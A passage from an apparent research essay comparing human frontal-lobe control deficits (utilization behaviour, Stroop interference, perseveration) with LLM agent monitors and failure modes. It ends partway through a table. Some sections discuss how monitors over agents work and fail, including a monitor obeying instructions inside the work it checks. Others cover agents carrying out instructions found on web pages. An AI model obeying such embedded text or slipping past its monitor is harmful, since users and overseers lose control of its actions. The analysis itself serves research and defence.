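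The direction of the result was predictable from the design. More surprisingly, the system without its Monitor made illegal moves more than twice as often as GPT-4 alone when given two examples. One possible reason is that the Actor must always propose two different moves. When it finds only one good move, the second may well be illegal, and without the Monitor nothing filters it out.

The Monitor was very reliable. In one run the full system failed on six problems, and Mondal and colleagues traced each failure to the modules responsible. They found no errors by the Monitor, although the same model had made illegal moves 30% of the time when it worked alone. The Monitor's task was much easier because it only had to check a single move against two rules, and it had examples that showed how to apply them step by step.

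Few real monitors have such a well-defined task. The monitor in Claude Code's auto mode has to determine what a user meant to authorise, which can't be done with a pair of rules.

The Monitor also had no instruction to check for progress. In all six failures, the system made legal moves that brought it no closer to its subgoal, and in five of them it returned to an earlier position. The same limitation appeared on four-disk problems, where the system made no illegal moves but solved only 24%.

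These results come from a preview version of GPT-4 from March 2023. With a smaller model, Llama 3 70B, the full system reduced illegal moves from 34% to 2%, so the benefit was not limited to GPT-4. The 31% measures how much GPT-4 depended on the Monitor for this puzzle. Models have improved greatly since then, and a newer model that rarely makes illegal moves would gain little from this check.

### Is the Monitor like the anterior cingulate?

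Mondal and colleagues liken the Monitor to the anterior cingulate because that region helps monitor conflict, but the two compute different things. Suppose the Actor's two candidate moves had activations like those of the responses in Botvinick and colleagues' model, again with a weight of −1.

| Candidate moves | Conflict | The Monitor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legal at 0.9, illegal at 0.1 | 0.09 | Accepts the first, rejects the second |
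| Illegal at 0.9, legal at 0.1 | 0.09 | Rejects the first, accepts the second |
| Legal at 0.5, legal at 0.5 | 0.25 | Accepts both |

A conflict monitor can't distinguish the first two cases and reacts most strongly to the third, in which nothing is wrong. The planner's Monitor reacts to the illegal move however strongly the Actor favours it. It also explains which rule the move breaks, while a conflict signal is only a number. The Monitor can do both because Mondal and colleagues wrote the rules into its instructions. These written rules also avoid the circularity that Cipolotti and colleagues describe, since people supply the standard of correctness and the Monitor doesn't have to derive it from the Actor.

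The effects of removal differ too. Without the Monitor, the share of the planner's moves that were illegal rose from zero to almost a third. Most patients with anterior cingulate damage perform control tasks about as well as other people. The comparison is imperfect because the patients did different tasks from the planner, their lesions were often partial, and their brains had time to adapt. Still, an engineer who relied on the lesion studies to predict the effect of removing the Monitor would have underestimated the harm.

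A looser version of the comparison still holds. Botvinick and colleagues regarded conflict as one of several events that the anterior cingulate responds to, all of them signs that a person needs to adjust their attention. An illegal move could be another such sign. But on that reading almost any check on an agent would resemble the anterior cingulate, so the comparison would not help an engineer choose between designs.

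### Monitors that measure uncertainty

A newer design is closer to conflict monitoring. *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds two monitors to deep search agents, which answer difficult questions by searching the web many times. A fast monitor checks every step with a simple calculation. When it finds something unusual, it triggers a slow monitor, a language model that examines the step in detail.

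The fast monitor compares the uncertainty in the retrieved documents, meaning how much they differ, with the agent's own uncertainty. It groups the documents by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the documents are spread across them. If five equally weighted documents all fall into one group, the entropy is 0. If they split three to two, it is about 0.67. The monitor measures the agent's uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities the model gives to possible next words as it reasons.

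An agent ought to be unsure when its sources disagree, so Sun and colleagues did not treat uncertainty as a fault in itself. They used steps from successful runs to fit a straight line that predicts the agent's uncertainty from the documents' uncertainty. The fast monitor flags a step when the agent's uncertainty is more than two standard deviations above or below the line.

Suppose the line predicts an uncertainty of 0.2 when the documents agree and 0.54 when they split three to two, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An agent with an uncertainty of 0.3 is within the normal range in the first case. In the second, it is 0.24 below the prediction, so the monitor flags it as too confident. Like Botvinick and colleagues' measure, this result indicates a need for more control without identifying the mistake. Their measure can't flag an agent that has settled firmly on one answer, but this monitor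 can if the documents disagree.

The slow monitor looks up two similar steps from past successes and two from past failures, decides whether the agent has made an error, and if so writes a suggestion into the agent's context. Sun and colleagues tested the system with three base agents on four sets of questions. Average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 63.2% for the strongest agent, from 44.5% to 49.3% for the second, and from 27.2% to 41.1% for the weakest.

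An ordinary language-model critic that checked every step produced smaller gains than the two monitors and added 12% to 22% to the running time, compared with 3% to 7% for the monitors. Using a quick signal to decide when to run a slower check seems to work well here. Norman and Shallice's account would suggest the same design for a supervisor with limited capacity, although an engineer trying to save computing time could easily have arrived at it without their account.

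Sun and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using one set of 100 questions. The strongest agent answered 51 correctly without monitoring and 62 with it. When the fast monitor could no longer compare the agent's uncertainty with the documents, the score fell to 57. Without the slow monitor's records of past runs, it fell to 53, losing most of the gain. The records mattered less for the weakest agent, which answered 5 questions correctly without monitoring, 29 with the full system, and 23 without the records. Some of these differences are only a few questions.

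Two human reviewers agreed that the slow monitor's suggestions were reasonable in 73% to 80% of the cases they examined, depending on the agent and the questions. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues gave language models records of failed runs and asked which step had caused the failure. On the automatically generated records, GPT-5 picked the right step 14% of the time by itself and 51% of the time with examples from other runs.

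### Judging difficulty, and handing over to a person

Some systems monitor the task before the base agent has done anything. *Before you ‹think›, monitor* (Oh, 2025) describes one based on psychologist John Flavell's 1979 theory of how people monitor their own thinking. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, first rates a problem's difficulty from 0 to 1. The rating determines how much text the model may write and how random its word choices are. A problem rated 0.5 gets 600 tokens (short pieces of text), while one rated 1 gets 800. The model then chooses from 20 strategies, solves the problem and scores its own answer. If the score is below 0.85, it starts again, with a limit of three attempts.

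On 659 school arithmetic problems, the system got 75.42% right. Two methods that only checked answers afterwards got 68.44% and 67.07%, but ran faster. Oh attributes the improvement to better first attempts, since the system solved about 70% of the problems on the first cycle. But Oh did not test the system without the difficulty rating, so the rating may have contributed little. The list of strategies could also explain the improvement, because other researchers had compiled it using a stronger model, GPT-4, to label the skills needed for problems from the same collection. The results come from a single run, and Oh calls them preliminary.

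A monitor can also watch for fixed warning signs and call a person. In Xu (2025), *Agentic Metacognition*, a second agent hands the task to a human if the base agent keeps repeating an action, takes unusually long, or faces a task that is too complex or ambiguous. The human receives the history of the task and an explanation of what went wrong. The repetition rule might, for example, trigger after three identical calls to the same tool. That rule would catch some of the loops that the Modular Agentic Planner's Monitor allowed, without checking whether each action was legal.

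Xu reports that success rose from 75.78% of 512 runs to 83.56% of 517 runs and credits the monitoring layer. Handovers to a human can't explain this improvement, though they may well be a good idea. The monitored runs included only three handovers, and only one led to success. If that run had failed, the success rate would still have been 83.37%. The average run also lasted about a hundred-thousandth of a second without the monitor and about a ten-thousandth with it, far too short for a language model to answer or a person to take over.

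## Capture by cues in the environment

In Norman and Shallice's model, the sight of an object can start an action, and the supervisor holds back actions that don't serve the current goal. In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients who seemed to have lost this restraint. He showed each patient an everyday object, such as a glass, and brought it within reach without explaining why. Most people would ask what to do with it. Lhermitte's patients took the object and used it, a symptom he named utilization behaviour.

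The patients usually perform the actions competently, but nobody asked for them. Iaccarino and colleagues give the example of a patient who can still hang a picture, from measuring the wall to picking up the hammer. The patients notice nothing odd about their actions and say that they wanted to do them.

Lhermitte's later *Human autonomy and the frontal lobes. Part II* (1986) follows two patients, each with damage to one frontal lobe, through more complicated situations in a doctor's office, a lecture room, a car, a garden and an apartment. When Lhermitte described his home as a museum, they stared at the furniture and commented on each picture. He called this wider dependence on the surroundings environmental dependency syndrome. The syndrome also includes imitation behaviour, in which patients copy an examiner's gestures without being asked.

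Other doctors reported similar cases. Hoffmann and Bill described a former teacher who came into a lecture room that had a board and pens, and soon began teaching the doctors as if they were his pupils. A 37-year-old patient of Assal's read aloud all the writing around her, including cards and magazines.

### Lost supervision or a misunderstood request

Neurologists have mostly argued over two explanations. In one, based on Norman and Shallice's model, seeing scissors activates the schema for cutting, as it does in anyone, but the damaged supervisor no longer inhibits that schema. Besnard and colleagues proposed the other, the social hypothesis, in 2011. A doctor who puts scissors in front of a patient during an examination might well want the patient to use them. According to this hypothesis, these patients have trouble working out what other people intend, so they take the scissors as a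 request to use them.

The museum visit fits either explanation. The pictures may have triggered the commentary, or the patients may have thought Lhermitte wanted them to play along.

In *The origins of utilisation behaviour*, Shallice, Burgess and colleagues (1989) tested a man with damage to the lower inner part of both frontal lobes. They gave him other tasks and did not draw his attention to the objects nearby, which made a misunderstanding less likely. He still picked up the objects and used them. They called this the incidental form. In the induced form, patients use objects only when the examiner follows Lhermitte's procedure.

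The man did this more often during tasks that involved listening and speaking than during tasks that involved looking and moving. Contention scheduling can explain the difference, because schemas that need the same hand suppress each other, and a spoken task leaves the hands free. The social hypothesis does not obviously explain it. But he used objects most often in the short gaps between tasks, which is consistent with both explanations. No other schema was competing for his hands then, and he may also have been waiting for the next instruction.

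Besnard and colleagues tried both procedures, and a third of their own, on 60 patients, 30 of whom had frontal damage. In the new procedure, the examiner suddenly uncovered some objects while the patient was describing an everyday activity.

Other researchers looked for the symptom in degenerative diseases. Ghosh and colleagues studied the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, which damages the frontal lobes and changes people's personality and social behaviour. Lagarde and colleagues tested 18 patients with this dementia and 21 with progressive supranuclear palsy (*The clinical and anatomical heterogeneity of environmental dependency phenomena*, 2013). Flanagan, Lagarde and colleagues analysed the records of 32 patients with the same dementia (*Executive and social-cognitive determinants of environmental dependency syndrome in behavioural frontotemporal dementia*).

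| Study | Patients | Procedure | Utilization behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besnard and colleagues | 60 with various brain lesions | Incidental | 0 |
| Besnard and colleagues | 30 with frontal lesions | Induced | 3 |
| Besnard and colleagues | 30 with frontal lesions | Describing an activity | 12 |
| Lagarde and colleagues | 39 with degenerative disease | Close to incidental | 2 |
| Flanagan and colleagues | 32 with frontotemporal dementia | Close to incidental | 5 |
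| Ghosh and colleagues | Frontotemporal dementia | Tests and personal history | 78% |

The social hypothesis is hard to reconcile with Ghosh and colleagues' finding of the incidental form in 66% of their patients, and the other explanation is just as hard to reconcile with Besnard's finding of none in 60. Differences in patients and methods probably explain some of the variation. Flanagan's patients were at an early stage of the disease, while Ghosh's were at a later stage, and Ghosh also used reports of how patients behaved at home.

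If lost supervision causes these symptoms, patients who have them should also do badly on other tests of executive function, but the evidence for that is weak. In Besnard's study, frontal patients who depended on their surroundings differed from other frontal patients only in their time on the Stroop test. Lagarde and colleagues found that grasping, a related symptom, correlated with every executive test except the Stroop, but imitation did not.

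Flanagan and colleagues compared the two explanations by giving patients executive tests and asking them to judge social blunders in short stories, which requires understanding what the characters intend. No score predicted utilization behaviour, but with only five cases, the study was unlikely to find a predictor. Scores of both kinds predicted imitation, which Flanagan and colleagues see as some support for both explanations. Taken at face value, however, their published coefficients link better understanding of intentions to more imitation, the opposite of what the social explanation predicts.

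I find what happened after a correction more informative.

Of the 13 patients who imitated the doctor, five stopped when the doctor told them to, and eight stopped but soon started again. A correction should clear up a misunderstanding, so those eight may instead have been unable to keep to the correction, or may have forgotten it. Four of the five patients who used objects stopped when told to, so a misunderstanding remains more plausible for them.

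### The Stroop task in people and models

Healthy people also find it hard not to read, although they can usually avoid saying the word aloud. They name red ink more slowly when it spells "green" than when it spells "house". The ink colour has no such effect when they read the word. *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* describes a computer model that explains this with two pathways, a strong one for reading and a weaker one for naming colours. Simulated prefrontal neurons represent the current task and send extra activity to the pathway it needs. Without this extra activity, the reading pathway tends to determine the response.

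In *Deficient executive control in transformer attention*, published in PNAS Nexus in June 2026, Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the Stroop task, using images of up to 40 words. According to EurekAlert!'s *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o named 91% of the ink colours correctly in lists of five mismatched words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of 40. Claude's accuracy held up for longer lists, but still fell from 76% with 20 words to 24% with 40, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*. People stay at around 95% even in tests that last up to an hour.

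The models' mistakes came from reading the words. Patel told Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, that accuracy was almost perfect when strings of Xs replaced the words. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, the models could also read the words almost perfectly. Poor vision is therefore an unlikely explanation, unlike in the dementia study.

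The models failed when a long list was combined with competing words. Length alone can't explain the errors, because the models made few errors when the list contained Xs instead. They probably didn't misunderstand the task either, because GPT-4o could do it when the list was short.

In one conversation, the researchers sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet an image of ten colour words printed in mismatched colours, with no instructions. Claude recognised the Stroop task and matched each word with a colour, but got seven of the ten right. Like the man at the water fountain, it had the relevant knowledge and still made mistakes. A single conversation can't establish how often this happens.

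Lists that mixed matched and mismatched words were even harder, and accuracy on the mismatched ones fell to almost zero. A study of people suggests a possible reason. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* (Roca, García and colleagues, 2018) describes a man with frontotemporal dementia who was asked to list words beginning with P and then animals. After naming four animals, he named one that began with P, then went back to listing P words that weren't animals until his time ran out. The animal fitted both rules and seems to have revived the old one. A healthy 70-year-old lawyer made the same kind of slip.

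Roca and colleagues tested 101 healthy people on a series of short memory tasks. In one, people repeated numbers in order and then had to switch to repeating them backwards. They made more errors on the item after a sequence like 2-8-8-2, which has the same answer under either rule. Their errors didn't always follow the old rule, so the interference may be more general.

A matched colour word also fits two rules, because reading it and naming its ink give the same answer. If the human finding carries over, a model should make more errors on mismatched words that come straight after matched ones. Researchers could check this from the order of the errors. However, models' tendency to continue patterns in their own output could also produce this result, so a positive result would not show that the cause is the same as in humans.

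Patel and colleagues also ran a smaller test in September 2025 on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found only slight improvements. GPT-5 could get everything right by writing and running code. Patel regards this as avoiding the task, much as a person could by blurring their vision. This objection matters to a psychologist measuring inhibition, but an engineer who needs the right colours can let the model use code.

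### Is the design of the models to blame?

Patel and colleagues attribute the collapse to the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which they say has no explicit mechanism for executive control. But *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found much less interference in some large models. It tested 54 models on a text version of the task, with a written label in place of the ink. The models' average accuracy fell from 92.6% on matched items to 55.5% on mismatched ones, while people's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. In the nine largest models, the drop was 4.3 percentage points bigger than in people, a difference that could be due to chance.

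These models did not have to work through an image of 40 words, so they might still fail on Patel's lists. Hou and colleagues also found no reliable trend with size across all 54 models. Still, the design does not seem to make large interference on single items unavoidable. In another test, the models had to respond to one colour and hold back at others. The nine largest never responded when they should have held back, while people did so 21.4% of the time. Only the people had to answer quickly, though.

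In *Machine Psychophysics*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion than Patel from similar tasks. They tested 108 models that take both images and text, and most were less accurate when the cues conflicted. GPT-4o handled the ordinary version but had more difficulty when the possible answers were themselves words in conflicting colours. Luo and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as a limited form of human-like executive function. Both groups found that conflict lowers accuracy, so that result alone doesn't show whether a model has executive control.

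The wording of the question also affects accuracy. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the model Qwen2-VL got 60.0% of the mismatched items right when given a short question about the ink colour, but only 31.1% when a longer instruction told it to ignore the written word. Mentioning the word may have drawn attention to it, although the two prompts also differed in other ways. Across nine further wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%.

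Some of these errors could be misunderstandings of the question. Teker and colleagues asked most of their models, "What color is the word in this image?" They acknowledge that this could mean either the ink or the colour the word names. A model that answers "blue" when the word "blue" is printed in red ink may have taken the question to be about the named colour, which is close to what the social hypothesis proposes for patients.

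Teker and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that matches images to captions and doesn't generate answers. It picked the right ink colour for about 20% of mismatched words, but about 78% when the letters were scrambled into nonsense. They then altered CLIP's internal representation of the images. Changes along directions related to words reliably shifted its choices, while changes related to colour had much less effect.

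CLIP's strong bias toward words resembles the strong reading pathway in the model of human performance, but CLIP had no supervisor that could fail. Such a bias can therefore produce Stroop errors by itself, and an engineer who sees these errors can't conclude that a supervisor has failed.

### Agents on a cluttered screen

Agents that operate a computer through its screen constantly encounter distracting cues. *Caution for the Environment* (2024) tested them with pop-ups, search results, recommendations and chat messages that were irrelevant to the user's goal but had not been planted to attack the agent. According to *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), which summarises the study, both general-purpose models and models specialised for such work were susceptible to distraction, and better perception alone did not reliably help.

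Asking a model to reason step by step helped it interpret the screen, but could also make it more distractible. This may be because describing a pop-up in its reasoning adds more text about the pop-up to the model's context. Reasoning does help on some simpler tests. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) found that it improved performance on the flanker task, in which the model has to respond to a central letter and ignore the letters around it.

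Distraction can also build up over a task. An agent that opens the wrong menu sees a different screen at the next step, with new things to misread. *Focused Omni-Modal GUI Agents* (2026) calls this sequential distraction. By the fourth step, one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, had lost half of its initial accuracy at choosing the right type of action. With FocusGUI, a method for concentrating on what is relevant at each step, the agent kept 86.8% of its initial accuracy.

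Another possible protection is to have one model plan and another carry out the plan, so that less of the clutter reaches the planner. *Decoupling Reasoning from Action* (Sompalle, 2026) compared a single GPT-4o agent with a version that had separate parts for planning, execution and memory. Each attempted 15 tasks at each of six distraction levels, ranging from 6 to 25 distractors.

Both versions finished every task, so the experiment can't show that separation prevents failures. With few distractors, the single agent scored higher on all five quality measures, including 8.08 out of 10 against 7.12 for filling in the details of tool calls correctly. Sompalle bases the case for separation on running time. As distractors increased, the single agent's time rose from 71 to 231 seconds and the separated version's from 189 to 260. The separated version slowed down much less but was still slower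 with 25 distractors.

Separating the planner from the executor also introduces a handoff between them, which *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found was an important source of failure. The plan is only more text in the executor's context, like the rules that the PocketOS agent broke, so the executor may follow a cue on the screen instead if the cue is strong enough.

### Failing to inhibit or misjudging the speaker

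An agent sometimes follows text that it was only supposed to read. For example, an agent summarising a web page may carry out an instruction written on the page. The two explanations of utilization behaviour suggest different faults. The agent may have recognised that the instruction came from the page but failed to hold back the action, or it may have mistaken the instruction for one from its user.

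The second mistake is easier for a language model to make than for a patient, who can see who is talking. A model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page in the same context, and has to tell them apart by markers and wording. *What Color Is the Text?* (2025) puts the request even closer to the distracting content by writing the question inside the image, next to the conflicting colour word, and reports that models still have not overcome the Stroop effect.

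Engineers could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Change | If the agent fails to inhibit | If it misjudges the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the instruction into a statement about the same tempting action | It often still acts | It mostly stops |
| Mark clearly that the text comes from the page | Little improvement | Large improvement |
| Keep the speaker clear but make the cue less noticeable | Large improvement | Little improvement |

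Asking the agent afterwards who wrote the instruction would be less useful, because it might work out the right answer when asked even if it had mistaken the author when it acted.

The evidence from existing studies is only suggestive. MIRAGE-Bench notes that agents seem to resist distraction better when they receive a text description of the page's structure along with the screenshot. The description might help an agent recognise that a message belongs to a pop-up, or it might just make the screen easier to interpret. The harmless distractions are ambiguous too, because a button that reads "Continue" looks like a request even if nobody meant it as one.

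A monitor's failure may also come from either capture by a cue or confusion about who is speaking. A model that judges other models' work may prefer an answer because it is long or sounds confident. Length and a confident tone aren't instructions, so confusion about the speaker is a poor explanation, and labelling the source is unlikely to help much. If a monitor obeys an instruction inside the work it is checking, either explanation is possible. Withholding tool results from the monitor, as Claude Code's auto mode does, should help whichever explanation is right. The base agent can't be protected this way because it has to read those results to do its job.

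### Applying the three criteria

Cue capture in models partly meets Schulz and Scheuber's cause criterion. When Patel and colleagues replaced colour words with Xs, the errors almost disappeared, so the words helped to cause them. In patients, however, the symptoms appeared after brain damage. The equivalent experiment would remove the supervisor from an AI system that ignores distracting cues and test whether the cues begin to control it. Removing the Modular Agentic Planner's Monitor did not test this, because the planner faced no distracting cues on a screen.

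The evidence also partly meets the alternatives criterion. The Xs make poor vision and list length unlikely explanations for Patel's results, but ambiguous questions may explain some of Teker's. A model might also be imitating descriptions of the Stroop effect from its training text. Imitation seems unlikely to explain GPT-4o's 15%, since people rarely make errors in such experiments, but a forecast of the kind Schulz and Scheuber recommend would test this better.

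The comparison is weakest in matching human mechanisms to machine ones. Neurologists still disagree about which process fails in utilization behaviour, so there is no settled human mechanism to compare with a machine's. An agent that clicks on an irrelevant pop-up resembles Lhermitte's patients, but an engineer can't determine from the resemblance alone whether to weaken the cue or label its source.

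The Stroop task offers a closer comparison because its human mechanism is better understood. But healthy people adjust after the first trial or two, while GPT-4o did worse as the list got longer. If GPT-4o's decline comes from a lack of supervision, patients with damage to the outer side of the left frontal lobe should also get worse over a long list of mismatched color words. Reminding either the patient or the model of the task partway through should then reduce the errors.

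## Perseveration: repeating an action after it has failed

A person's own last response can be the cue that controls what they do next. Neurologists call it perseveration when a patient continues or repeats a response after it is no longer correct. The best-known test for perseveration is a card game.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sees four cards showing one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The person matches each card from a deck of 128 to one of the four, and the examiner says only whether the match was correct. A card with two red crosses goes with the triangle if the rule is colour, with the stars if it is number, and with the yellow crosses if it is shape. After ten correct matches in a row, the examiner changes the rule without saying so. The test ends when the person has completed six of these runs, which psychologists call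 categories, or has used up the deck.

In Norman and Shallice's terms, ten successes strengthen the schema for sorting by colour, and the supervisor has to weaken it when the feedback changes to "incorrect". If it doesn't, the person keeps sorting by colour. Some patients do this even while saying that their choices are wrong.

### Milner's patients

The psychologist Brenda Milner knew that monkeys, dogs and cats with frontal damage had trouble when an experimenter changed a rule they had learned. In Montreal she gave the card test to patients before and after brain surgery, mostly for epilepsy, and published the result in 1963. Kolb (2022), in *Brenda Milner*, gives these averages from a chapter she published a year later:

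| Area removed | Categories before | Categories after | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer frontal lobe | 3.3 | 1.4 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Underside of the frontal lobe and temporal lobe | 5.3 | 4.9 | 24.7 | 27.6 |
| Back of the brain | 4.5 | 4.6 | 39.8 | 31.0 |

The first group was already doing worse before surgery, but it was the only one that got much worse afterwards. According to a summary of the 1963 paper by Martínez Toledo and Cuesta Torres, in *Effects of Different Brain Lesions on Card Sorting*, 71 patients took the test both before and after their operations. Perseverative errors rose in the patients with outer frontal damage and fell in the others. Lesion size did not explain this, because the five patients with the smallest outer frontal removals still did worse than the twelve with the largest removals elsewhere.

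The test is much less reliable for locating brain damage in an individual patient. *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test Performance as a Measure of Frontal Lobe Damage* (1991) compared 91 people with stable brain lesions and found no significant difference in performance between those with frontal damage and those with damage elsewhere. Some people with extensive frontal damage did well, and some without frontal damage failed. Even so, according to *Multiple Levels of Control Processes for Wisconsin Card Sorts*, the test long remained the gold standard for assessing executive function.

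### Three kinds of perseveration

Clinicians have never fully agreed on how to classify perseveration, but *Perseveration Found in a Human Drawing Task* describes a common division into three kinds.

A patient who is **stuck in a rule** keeps to one type of response, as Milner's patients did. The patient's movements vary because each new card may belong in a different pile, but the rule stays the same. In **recurrence**, a patient responds to something new with an earlier response. For example, after correctly naming a cup, a patient might call a spoon "cup" too. The third kind is an **inability to stop**. *We Move or Are We Moved?* describes patients who can't let go after a handshake, or who draw loop after loop when asked for one.

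These kinds tend to occur in different illnesses. Recurrence is common in people who have lost language after brain damage, and getting stuck in a rule is common in Parkinson's disease. Researchers have linked the inability to stop to damage in the right hemisphere. Clinicians tend to attribute getting stuck in a rule to a failure of executive function, and recurrence to a memory of the earlier response that remains too active.

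Individual cases can be hard to classify. Kolb shows the work of a frontal patient who had to invent as many abstract doodles as she could. After several minutes she had drawn four, all much alike. When the examiner encouraged her to try something else, she drew three stick figures. She may have been stuck on one type of drawing, or each drawing may have triggered the next.

### Card sorting by language models

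Some models from 2024 matched healthy adults at card sorting when they reasoned in writing first. In *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025) gave a 64-card version of the task to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and to 30 people aged 20 to 35. When the models read descriptions of the cards and reasoned step by step, they completed an average of 4.6 to 5.0 categories, compared with 4.7 for people. When the models had to answer directly, none averaged more than 0.5.

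With reasoning, Claude made 6.3 perseverative errors per run, slightly fewer than the 6.9 people made. Nobody can avoid all such errors, because the first sign of a new rule is usually a mistake. Claude completed five categories in every run, so the rule changed five times. That works out to only a little more than one perseverative error per change.

To check whether the models remembered the test from their training text, Hao and colleagues replaced the cards with alien planetary systems that differed in their orbits, atmospheres and numbers of moons. The results were much the same, so familiarity with the usual cards does not explain them. Changing the instructions had a larger effect. Gemini's average fell from 4.8 categories to 2.6 when Hao and colleagues left out a sentence saying that the rule would never combine features.

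*A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), from the same team as *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, reports much worse results for open models that were not allowed to reason. Six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters (weights) were tested on 102 cards. They sorted 27% to 44% correctly, while people usually manage 70% to 80%. Between 31% and 50% of the models' answers followed the previous rule, and this share did not fall as they saw more cards under the new one.

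These figures don't necessarily mean the models were stuck on the previous rule. The rules came in the order number, shape, colour, number, colour, shape, so a model that ignored the feedback and always sorted by number would be right in two of the six blocks. In two more, its answers would count as perseverative, because number had been the previous rule. Gemma 2 9B came fairly close to this pattern, with 27% correct and 36% perseverative answers. Qwen2 7B did not, because half its answers followed the previous rule and only 6% were other errors.

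de Langis and colleagues ruled out reasoning because the human test asks for quick responses. That makes for a fairer comparison with people, but an engineer needs to know how a model will perform in the system that uses it. Hao's results suggest that the same model can be very good or very bad at changing rules, depending on whether it has room to reason.

### Playing the patient

Hao and colleagues also asked the models to act as if they had trouble keeping a goal in mind, inhibiting responses, or updating a rule. Claude's average fell from 5.0 categories to 3.2 when it simulated trouble with goals, 1.5 with inhibition, and 3.6 with updating. The researchers compare these patterns to those of patients with different frontal lesions, and suggest that the models' ability to change rules may have a structure similar to the brain's.

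The extrapolation objection applies most plainly here, because the instructions alone could produce this result. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be reproducing stereotypes of patients.

The errors don't fit the clinical descriptions especially well either. Claude made 8.6 perseverative errors when it acted as if it had trouble updating a rule and more than 12 in each of the other roles, although trouble updating a rule ought to cause the most perseveration. When Gemini acted as if it couldn't inhibit responses, its perseverative errors barely changed, while its other errors rose from 3.5 to 20.1. This may be partly because a model that completes few categories goes through few rule changes, so it has fewer chances to perseverate.

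### The infant's error

In one developmental psychology experiment, a researcher repeatedly hides a toy under box A and then, in plain view, puts it under box B. Infants of 8 to 12 months often still reach for A. Han, Song and colleagues (2024) tried something similar on language models in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*. They showed each model a series of multiple-choice questions whose answer was always A, followed by one whose answer was B.

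The largest effect was in Llama 3 8B. After 25 arithmetic examples, its accuracy was 36% when the example answers varied and 6% when they were all A. The 70-billion-parameter version fell only from 28% to 24%, and Qwen1.5 7B improved from 86% to 92%. Each question had two options, so the 8B model's 36% with varied answers was already worse than guessing, and perseveration can't have been its only problem.

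No answer had failed in this experiment. Examples in a model's context are meant to show it what to do, so it could reasonably infer that a run of 25 As is part of the task. Repeating a command after an error message is harder to justify, because the message shows that the command failed.

### What an error message does to a small agent

When an agent's command fails, the surrounding software usually adds the command and the error message to the context and asks the model to continue. Engineers expect the error message to make the model less likely to repeat the command. Gumaan (2026) tested this in *Feedback That Backfires*, using six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) from four families.

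Gumaan calls the measure corrective gain. It compares the probability that the model will write the failed call before the attempt with the probability afterwards:

corrective gain = log P(call, before the attempt) − log P(call, after the call and its error message)

A positive gain means that the record of the failure made the call less likely, as it should. Suppose the probability of the call rises from 1% before the record to 5% after it. With natural logarithms, the gain is log 0.01 − log 0.05 = −1.61, so the record has made a repeat more likely.

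However, the record both gives the model the text of the call, which the model may copy, and shows that the call failed. To separate these effects, Gumaan also tried a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked.

copying = log P(call, after the call and a neutral reply) − log P(call, before the attempt)

meaning = log P(call, after the call and its error message) − log P(call, after the call and a neutral reply)

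The copying and meaning terms add up to the negative of the gain. If the neutral reply in the example raises the probability from 1% to 6%, the copying term is +1.79. If the error message then lowers it to 5%, the meaning term is −0.18. The model responds to the error message's meaning to some extent, but copying has ten times the effect.

Gumaan tested all six models in a simulated office with twelve tools, such as a calendar and a contact list. The failing calls contained typical mistakes, such as a missing argument or a misspelled tool name. The gain was negative for every model and for at least 90% of individual calls. When Gumaan compared four possible next calls (the failed one, the right one and two other wrong ones), the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

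Copying accounted for 83% of the effect. The meaning term was small and made the failed action more likely instead of less, possibly because the error messages repeated the names of the tool and the argument. In a second set of tests, three of the models repaired Python programs and received real error messages. These messages made the failed program slightly less likely, but the effect of copying was about 61 times as large.

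Copying also made the correct call more likely, because the correct call usually differed from the failed one by only a word or a value, but it increased the likelihood of the failed call far more. Most of the effect disappeared when the context recorded a different wrong call as the failure, so the presence of just any failed call is not enough to produce it.

If each model had always chosen its most probable next word, the smallest would have repeated the failed call verbatim 43% of the time, while Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B would never have done so. For those two, the record made repeating the call more likely, but not by enough to change what they wrote.

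### Ways to break the loop

Shortening the error message to a bare category made no measurable difference to how often the failed call was repeated, and neither did adding a hint about the correct argument. This is consistent with copying as the cause, since a clearer message shouldn't do much to prevent copying. Quoting the failed call in the message made a repeat somewhat more likely, and a second failure of the same call made a repeat much more likely.

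Instructing the model not to repeat failed calls did not change the probability that it would repeat them. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong, which the software can generate without another model, removed 76% of the effect. Replacing it with only a note that the first attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call's text.

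Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, work freely on 24 office tasks, taking up to six steps on each. One further remedy deleted the failed attempt from the context, and another prevented the model from generating a call that had already failed.

| What the software did after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
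| Kept the call and the error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
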